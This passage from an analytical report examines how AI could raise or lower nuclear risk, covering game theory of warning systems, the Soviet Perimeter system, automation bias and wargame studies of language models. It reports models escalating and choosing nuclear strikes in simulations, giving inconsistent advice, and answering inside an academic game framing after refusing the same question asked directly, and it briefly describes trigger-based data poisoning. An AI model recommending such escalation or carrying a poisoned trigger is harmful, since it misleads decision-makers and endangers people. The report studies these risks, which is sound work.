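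Such a state can lose from an agreement even if it reduces nuclear risk. In the earlier example, a state that would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war gains 5 units a year when the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose its stronger neighbour then fears escalation less, and the yearly chance of invasion rises from 2% to 4%. If the state would lose 300 units in an invasion, the added risk outweighs the gain, at 6 units a year against 5, and the state should refuse the agreement.

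One weakness in this reasoning is that invading a nuclear-armed state is one of the likelier ways to start a nuclear war, so an agreement that made invasion more tempting might not halve the nuclear risk. The argument also applies only to some measures. For example, a lock that stops a warhead from exploding in a fire doesn't make any state easier to invade.

### Two rivals and an untested warning system

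States can also run risks that none of them wants, because each is reacting to what the others might do. Suppose that countries A and B must each decide whether to speed up their nuclear warning with AI that nobody has tested properly. The numbers below are invented. If only one side has faster warning, it gains 2 units because its missiles are harder to destroy in their silos, and the other side loses 4. Each untested system also adds to the danger of a false alarm and an accidental war, and this added danger leaves both countries *h* units worse off, whichever of them owns the system.

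If *h* is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A speeds up** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by speeding up and 0 by holding back. If B speeds up, A gets −2 by speeding up and −5 by holding back. A therefore speeds up whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end with −2 each, although they could both have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each confess, although both would have done better if neither had. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would speed up even if it were certain that B would hold back.

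Now suppose that the AI is more dangerous, so that *h* is 3, and nothing else changes.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **A speeds up** | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

A's best choice now depends on B's. If B holds back, A gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets −6 by following and −7 by holding back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one can leave to catch a hare. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

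Even then, restraint can fail if each side doubts the other. State A might not want to speed up, but fear that state B will because B fears A. Schelling studied a similar problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the think tank RAND. He asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as two rational players each took account of the other's fear.

If *h* rises above 4, the dilemma disappears, because each side does better to hold back even if the other goes ahead.

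### Which game are states in?

The best evidence would be how states act when a rival holds back. A government that speeds up despite being sure of its rival's restraint is behaving as in a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties or a change in the payoffs will stop it. Slowing down after getting good information about the rival points to a stag hunt. If a government holds back for years while a rival goes ahead, that suggests it thinks the technology is too dangerous to copy.

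The United States appears to have treated automated launch as too dangerous to copy. It never built an equivalent of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on US-Russian arms control, said on ChinaTalk that taking people out of the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". But he expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" in early warning. Someone who believes this thinks *h* is small there. If AI reduced false alarms, *h* could even be negative, in which case A and B would both gain from each other's systems and have no reason to limit them.

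So the game probably differs between tasks. But the views of one former official are weak evidence even for the United States, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about national positions in general.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks *h* is 1 and B thinks it is 3, A will speed up whatever B does, and B, expecting this, will speed up too. In that case, test results that both sides accepted could do more good than assurances of peaceful intent.

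### What repeated play changes

Because states make this choice many times, restraint can be possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that A and B both hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both speed up for good. With *h* at 1, a cheater gains 1 unit a year until the discovery and loses 2 a year after that. If each state values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, it benefits from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than ten years. At 50%, two years of hidden cheating is enough.

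Repeated play can sustain restraint only if each state can notice the other's cheating, and new software is much harder to spot than a new missile silo. Both leaders must also expect the relationship to continue. A leader who thinks war may come this week has little reason to care about next year's benefits, so restraint that has lasted for decades could fail in a crisis, when it matters most. Even if both conditions hold, restraint isn't guaranteed. Two states that have always distrusted each other can go on speeding up indefinitely, each responding sensibly to the other.

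### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

In these games the added danger is an unwelcome side effect. A state could instead automate its nuclear weapons because the danger frightens its rival, and people often cite Perimeter as a precedent.

Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from interviews with the people who built and ran it. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), in a crisis the Soviet General Staff would send a radio bunker near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The bunker could then act alone if its instruments registered both a break in contact with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby. Its equipment would compose a launch order and transmit it to rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would fire without any action by their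 crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test at the time.

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. In Blair's version, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who relied partly on the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, writes in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that Perimeter lay half-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and for working links to the leadership. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. The Center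 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, retelling Thompson's article, puts one man there, while Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* has three duty officers.

A person who could refuse to fire would be a safeguard, but perhaps not a strong one. By the time that person had to decide, the sensors would have reported an attack and the leaders would seem to be dead. Armies also train soldiers to follow checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

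The reasons for building Perimeter are also disputed. The simplest explanation is that Soviet leaders wanted to be sure of retaliating if a surprise attack killed them. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says they believed President Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. McGuire argues that the Soviet leaders didn't trust their own people to fire. Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to launch early if they were sure of retaliation.

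Perimeter doesn't look like a tool of brinkmanship, because it could frighten an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, and the Soviet government kept it secret. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as "a fundamentally defensive system". Experts told ABC News that it could still exist (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009), and Yarynich said that Russia kept upgrading it.

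### The case for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own automated system for nuclear retaliation. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), they argued that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might disable the US command system before the president could order retaliation. To keep deterrence believable, they wrote, the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

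Their worry about time is reasonable, but the proposal guards against a missing order by making it more likely that an order is given when none should be. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership and is confident that its crews would obey a genuine order. It has also dealt with the problem by giving authority to people. According to Blair, some US commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They also risk a mistaken or rogue launch, but a commander can at least question whether the signs make sense.

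Very few scholars favour automating the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who expect AI to benefit much of the nuclear mission, want a person in the loop for every such decision.

### Would an automated threat frighten anyone?

Schwartz and Horowitz were interested in a more aggressive use of automation. Schelling compared brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system might likewise remove a leader's ability to back down, so that a threat to fire no longer looks like a bluff.

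They tested the idea with survey experiments on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version people stay in control of the launch, while in the other Russian AI will fire automatically if warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

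Each member of the public read one of the two versions. The MPs read both, in random order, because their sample was so small. The 2023 wording included a sentence stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys, which weakened the contrast. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

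| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia fires if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | About the same (39%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

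The MPs' answers are hard to interpret. They did not think Russia more likely to fire under automation, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The difference in willingness could also be due to chance. The sample was small, and if automation had no effect, a gap this large would still appear about 2% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz's article for a wider audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, says automation made the threats "more credible", which is true of the public but not of the MPs.

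Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it. Before the main comparison, participants read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in the 2023 survey, 35% of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored that warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit nuclear threat. The MPs' average estimate was 34.3% after the vaguer warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat, and 39.1% when the threat was automated.

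A real government would also have to persuade its rival that the machine was on. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirm this. In practice, proving that launch software has no human override may be as hard as proving that it has one, which an arms control agreement would require. A leader could bluff by secretly keeping an override. Actually giving up control would mean relying on sensors to distinguish a NATO strike from an exercise, and if both sides did this, neither could back down.

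Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and they expect most leaders to avoid them. They worry about leaders who fear losing a conventional war or being killed in a first strike. Those leaders also have the most to lose from an agreement that made nuclear danger less useful.

### Could automation make leaders more patient?

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov's account of Perimeter suggests that automation could lower the risk of war. A leader who launches on warning does so partly from fear that nobody will be able to order retaliation later. If an automatic system that responds only to explosions on the ground guarantees retaliation, the leader can wait to see whether anything explodes. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would then pass without a launch, because no warheads would land.

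The logic holds if the leader trusts the machine and the machine makes no mistakes. Neither is easy to show. Nobody has identified a crisis in which a Soviet leader waited because of Perimeter, and the claim comes from men who had worked on the system and had reason to present it favorably. RAND treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. A machine that stays off until a crisis would also be running when broken communications and real explosions are most likely. Replacing its fixed rules with machine learning could make its errors harder to foresee, especially since there is almost no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

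A guarantee of retaliation might also make a leader bolder. Someone who no longer fears a disarming strike can wait out an alarm, but might also push a rival harder in a dispute. Missile submarines provide much the same guarantee without software that can order a launch, though only for states that can build them and keep them hidden.

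## How could AI raise or lower the chance of nuclear use?

AI could cause a nuclear war most directly by launching missiles without human involvement, but few people want to build software that can do this. AI is more likely to change the risk indirectly, by affecting whether leaders believe an attack has begun, how long they have to decide, and whether they expect their own weapons to survive. Through each of these, it could raise or lower the risk. No government is known to have relied on modern AI in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes mostly from arithmetic, past accidents and simulations.

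### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose software classifies each unusual event in satellite and radar data as an attack or as something harmless, such as a research rocket. Better software raises fewer false alarms, but even very accurate software will usually be wrong when it reports an attack, because real attacks are very rare.

In this invented example, one event in 100,000 is a real attack, and the software catches 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. Out of 100 million events, 1,000 are attacks, and the software catches 999 of them. It also reports 99,999 of the 99,999,000 harmless events as attacks, so only about 1% of its 100,998 alarms are real.

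The table shows what happens if one thing changes at a time.

| Invented case | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 999 | 99,999 | 1% |
| One system with a tenth of the false alarms | 999 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent systems that must agree | 998 | 100 | 91% |
| Two systems that must agree, but the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 998 | 10,000 | 9% |
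| One system in a crisis, when 1 event in 1,000 is an attack | 99,900 | 99,900 | 50% |

Even if the system caught every attack, the first row would barely change, since nearly all the alarms would still be false. Adding a second system helps far more, as long as it makes different mistakes. This is why the United States checks satellite warnings against radar. Data fusion could weaken that check. If one program interprets both sensors, a flaw in the program can make them seem to agree, and the odds move from the third row to the fourth. Fusion therefore seems safest if officers can still see what each sensor reported on its own.

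The last row shows why a crisis is harder. Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously when war is likely, but half of the alarms in this example are still false.

Nobody can measure the error rates of missile-warning software well. Developers have plenty of data on harmless events in peacetime, so they can estimate how often the software raises a false alarm under those conditions. They have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so they must use test launches and simulations instead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, describe a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train these systems properly. In a crisis, forces disperse, rivals jam radars and unusual launches become more common, so a false-alarm rate from peacetime may not hold.

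A warning system can also miss a real attack. A state can usually miss fewer attacks by letting weaker signals trigger an alarm, but this also causes more false alarms. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a stealthy or very precise strike can push a state to adopt AI faster and more widely.

### More time for one leader, less for another

Supporters of AI in early warning say it would give leaders more time. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI will leave less time for human judgement. Both can be right because they describe different uses. Software that interprets a missile track faster gives a leader more time to decide, but software that helps an adversary choose targets and plan strikes faster leaves that leader with less.

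The use of AI that leaves less time for decisions may be arriving first. Military AI analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. They said that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" by comparison.

Extra minutes help only if a leader uses them to check whether an attack is real. Three more minutes might be enough to compare a satellite warning with radar data, or for the president to call the other side. But planners could also use the time to prepare more strike options, which would not help the leader judge whether the attack was real.

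### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds for doubt, can turn a software error into a human one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers who judge each alarm for themselves reject 99 of every 100 false ones. In the first row of the table, about 1,000 false alarms would then reach the next stage. If the officers come to trust the software and reject only 90 of every 100, about 10,000 would, even though the software is no worse than before.

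Shanahan expects the bias to be strongest when time is short, the evidence is unclear and people are under extreme stress. He also worries about errors spreading from one program to the next. If one program labels a truck as a missile launcher, a second uses that label to estimate the enemy's readiness, and a third drafts options for a commander, the options may look well supported even though they all rest on one bad label.

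The best-documented evidence from people in security roles on how AI could affect the chance of nuclear use is only indirect. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' recommendations.

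One worrying explanation could be that experts give too little weight to a machine's reliability. Another could be that 48 teams were too few to reveal a moderate effect. The study didn't test automation bias itself, because nobody gave the teams a wrong answer from a machine to see whether they would follow it. A proper test would show officers the same evidence with and without a mistaken machine judgement and compare their error rates.

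People can also trust machines too little. Petrov's doubts about his new satellites helped him in 1983, but an officer with the same doubts might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false. Fewer human errors, one of the main benefits supporters claim for AI, would then be lost. A program doesn't get tired on a night shift, and it could compare live warning data with the files for a planned exercise, which might have caught the mistake of 1979.

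A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, suggests using AI as a check that can calm a crisis but never escalate one. Errors in such a system could not start a war by themselves. However, a military that must always be able to fire on a genuine order would hesitate to let software block one, and an enemy planning a first strike would have a strong reason to hack it. Software that could only advise against firing would avoid the first problem, but automation bias would then matter again.

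### Language models as advisers

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that people already use these models to support decisions. An analyst might ask a model to summarise reports of a rival's troop movements, and the summary might omit a doubt expressed in the reports. A planner might then ask for options and get a list that leaves out the most useful one, such as a private message to the rival government. The president would still make the decision, but with less complete information about the threat and the possible responses.

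Researchers have tested how AI models behave in crises by having them play wargames. According to Lamparth and colleagues, when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, before today's chatbots, play became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several language models run fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

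Lamparth's team also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the Taiwan game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled them less. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but they were also more likely to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon. When the researchers asked a model to simulate a team of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", its choices did not differ significantly, although human advisers with such different views would presumably have disagreed.

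These models are now old, and the researchers warned in 2024 against following AI advice on strategy. More recent studies use newer models and include nuclear weapons.

### The King's College simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

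On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each had a number for scoring, from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only descriptions of the actions.

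No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included warnings as well as strikes.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost to the other models every time, and the median of its highest moves was 175, which means deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and the median rose to 900. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The result is still troubling, because a leader considering launch on warning always has a deadline, and a model that gave cautious advice in a test without one might give that leader different advice.

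### What the 95% counts

News reports mostly repeated one figure, 95%, but gave it different meanings. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats and signals, but the release also quotes Payne as saying that there was "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported a nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

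Payne uses 95% for two different counts, each 20 games out of 21. The first counts games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The second counts games in which at least one side reached level 450 or higher on the ladder, which he labels tactical use.

Level 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, but two higher levels, 850 (a threat against major cities) and 950 (a final warning), are only threats. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if no nuclear weapon was fired. According to Payne, threats of this kind came before any nuclear use three times. The number of games with an actual nuclear strike could be lower than 20, though it was probably still high.

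Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three of the 21 games, twice because of accidents built into the simulation. Once a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents across all the games. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950, and accidents raised them to 1,000, the level for full-scale war. Gemini was the only model that chose full-scale war deliberately, and it did so once.

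The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the stronger action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, they were told that their regime faced destruction and they had to consider all options. A player who was told these things and wanted to win could reasonably escalate. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, another researcher says the results offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics".

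These reasons don't justify dismissing the study, because real leaders also face rivals who reward aggression and advisers who tell them that time is running out. But the 95% figure describes what these models did under these rules, and it can't be used to estimate how likely a real adviser would be to recommend a nuclear strike.

### Advice that changes when someone asks again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and produced a very different result. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models answered multiple-choice questions on behalf of real countries instead of playing a long game. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each question five times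 with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Some of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure counts single choices and the second counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and both sides chose an action every turn, for about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one. Differences in scoring, deadlines, accidents and models could account for much of the rest. A low rate for a single answer is less reassuring if a staff consults a model dozens of times in a crisis.

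The models' answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. An officer who asked once could not know whether the model would answer differently the next time. The researchers used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer. A military could reduce that randomness, which would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

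The models' choices also depended on which country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in about 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. But a US analyst who asked a model to predict North Korea's next move might get an exaggerated picture of the danger and pass it on.

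Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike, though it should make no serious difference to strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision in an invented conflict over a resource called "oranium". Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so it could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

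### What simulations can and cannot show

The experiment with oranium also shows a limit of this method. Several models refused to answer when the researcher asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the strike was a move in an academic game. Researchers are therefore partly measuring how models play games. Human players also know they are playing, so a wargame with experts has a milder version of the same problem.

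Simulations are a good way to find a model's weaknesses before a military relies on it. They can show, for example, whether its advice changes with the language used, the deadline or a second attempt. If it does, it would be hard to argue that real stakes would make the model dependable.

Simulations of this kind cannot give the yearly chance of nuclear war. A real command system has officers who can question a recommendation, secret information that the models in these studies lacked, and procedures that differ between countries. A military might also adapt a model with its own data and instructions, which could make it better or worse. Jensen's team had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and Payne's models played only against other models. Neither study shows whether people would have decided differently without an AI adviser, which is the most important thing to know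 about its effect. To find out, researchers would need to put teams of experienced officers through the same simulated crisis, some with a model and some without, and compare their decisions.

### Breaking into nuclear command

AI can help hackers find and exploit software flaws faster. A breach of a nuclear command system could be dangerous even if the hacker can't launch a missile. A state might find an intruder in the network that carries its launch orders. The intruder may only be spying, but the same access could let an enemy cut the network at the start of a war. If this happens during a crisis, leaders may fear that they will soon be unable to order retaliation. They might raise the alert level, give commanders more authority to fire, or strike while they still can.

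The US military is replacing analogue technology in many parts of its nuclear command system with digital equipment. Hays expects this to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in networks, in radio links and among suppliers.

AI also helps defenders. A military can use it to search its own code and repair flaws before an enemy finds them, and Scharre and Depp say that the United States is making progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. It is unclear whether attack or defence gains more. Defenders can inspect their own systems, which an attacker usually can't, but they may need months to test and certify a repair to nuclear equipment, and an attacker needs only one flaw they missed.

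Defensive software can also cause trouble in a crisis, because an autonomous program that cuts off suspicious connections might block a real warning or a call from a foreign leader. Shanahan points out that it is harder to enforce limits on an advanced AI agent than to give it a task.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could make it harder to hide missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. It could search sonar recordings, satellite images and radar data for signs that people would miss. A state that expects an enemy to destroy these weapons has more reason to fire them early. Shanahan calls this an especially destabilising use of AI.

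Tracking has to be extremely good before a disarming strike makes sense. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy destroys every launcher it finds. If the enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has about a 0.5% chance of finding all 50, and five would survive on average. If the chance of finding each one rises to 99%, the chance of finding them all rises to about 61%. These figures are invented, but they show that a small improvement in already good tracking can make a large difference. Small arsenals are more vulnerable, since a state with ten launchers would have a 35% chance of losing all of them even if the chance of finding each were only 90%.

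In practice, tracking errors would probably not be independent. Bad weather could hide many launchers at once, and the attacker's weapons would sometimes miss. The launchers' owner can also use AI to plan less predictable movements or design better decoys. An attacker would have to be very confident that no surviving weapon would be fired back before taking the risk of striking.

A state's fear that a rival could use AI to find nearly all of its nuclear launchers may cause harm long before any rival can do so. The state can't easily tell whether its rival can find 90% of its launchers or 99%. It may respond by building more weapons or adopting launch on warning, as Su and colleagues expect some states to do if they doubt that their forces would survive. Launch on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if the rival's tracking never worked very well.

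### Forged and poisoned information

AI makes it easy to forge video, voices and documents. In a crisis, someone could release a false recording of a president ordering an attack. Experts might expose it within hours, but a government that fears an attack within minutes can't always wait. Shanahan also raises the possibility of disinformation designed to imitate the signs intelligence agencies watch for before a war.

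A forgery is most convincing when it seems to have several sources. A false report might appear on social media, then in a news story, then in an automated summary of both. An analyst who sees all three may count them as separate confirmations, although they all come from the same forgery. The fourth row of the table on false alarms shows the same failure, where the second system repeats the first system's mistakes.

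Poisoning is a slower method, in which an attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train a model. The model may work normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then give a wrong answer, so its developers may not notice the problem in testing. An attacker would need access to the right data, which is hard if a military collects it secretly, but easier if the model was trained on data from the public internet.

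A state without nuclear weapons, or a small group, could attempt either method. That makes forgery unusual among these dangers, because it could give a nuclear-armed state a false alarm that no other nuclear-armed state had caused or wanted.

### Which dangers do all states share?

Nobody can combine these effects into one reliable estimate. Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, are likely to outweigh the benefits. He sees little danger in other uses, such as research on warhead safety. That seems reasonable. The balance depends on how a state uses AI, and some uses that raise the overall danger are attractive to the state that adopts them.

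| Effect of AI | Who is worse off | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| A state's own software gives a false warning | That state, its rival and bystanders | Almost nobody |
| Officers or leaders accept bad machine advice | That state, its rival and bystanders | Almost nobody |
| An outsider forges evidence of an attack | The states that believe it | The forger |
| A state plans conventional strikes faster | Its rival, which has less time to decide | The state with the software |
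| A state breaks into a rival's nuclear command | The rival, and everyone if it panics | The intruder, if war comes |
| A state tracks hidden nuclear weapons | The weapons' owner, and everyone if it fires early | The state doing the tracking |

The top two rows offer the best prospects for agreement. A state that tests its warning software more carefully or trains its officers to question it spends some money and time but loses little advantage over its rival. A state with vulnerable missiles might, however, refuse a demand to reduce false alarms if doing so meant missing more attacks. Forgery by outsiders also threatens every nuclear-armed state, though some governments may want to keep the option of using forgeries to deceive a rival.

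However, as with locks on warheads, states may take many of these steps without an agreement. An agreement could still be useful if it led a careless state to test more or helped states learn from one another's mistakes.

Tracking and cyber operations are harder to limit because states would have to give up a valuable capability. A state that can find its enemy's submarines might hope to save its own cities by destroying those submarines early in a nuclear war. To accept a limit, it would have to believe that the limit lowered the risk of war enough to make up for losing that hope. It would also lose part of its ability to fight a conventional war, because the same sonar and satellites find ordinary warships and army units.

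## What have nuclear-armed states agreed about AI so far?

The nuclear-armed states' statements about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the principle that people must keep control over nuclear use. By December 2026, seven of the nine had publicly accepted this principle, and the United States and China had affirmed it together. Some of the statements apply only to the decision to fire, while others also apply to the warning that leads a president to consider firing. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed to any limits on using AI to track submarines or break into networks.

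### The Western promises of 2022

In January 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that key states declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the US to hold talks with Russia and with China on how AI might affect a crisis. The Arms Control Association quotes this recommendation, and most of the national statements that followed it, in its factsheet on keeping a human in the loop.

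A year later the leaders of the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT, known as the P5, issued a joint statement that did not mention AI. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and that each intended to maintain and strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use (TASS, *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны. Полный текст*). A launch by software alone would presumably count as unintended use, but a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning probably would not, since the order would be deliberate.

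In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. It encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make the same promise.

In August the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper for that year's NPT review conference. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In October the Biden administration made almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. It committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for these actions, whether the decision was to start nuclear use or to end it.

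"Informing" means the promise covers the sensors, analysts and advisers that the president relies on to know what is happening, and "executing" means it also covers the launch message and the launch crew. However, the quoted passages don't define which actions are critical. Confirming a missile attack surely is. It is less clear whether summarising intelligence for a morning briefing is, and a government that wanted to use a language model for that task could decide that it is not.

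### Biden and Xi in Lima

The United States and China had made little progress on nuclear arms or AI before their leaders linked the two subjects. Officials from both countries met for arms control talks in November 2023, but China later suspended the talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but observers did not believe these covered decisions about nuclear weapons.

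When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, both affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. An official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons.

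Because of that Chinese summary, other states do not have to rely on Washington's account of what Xi accepted. But the sentence is narrower than the Western formula of 2022, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. The two leaders also did not set up any talks to work out what human control would require.

### US law and a new president

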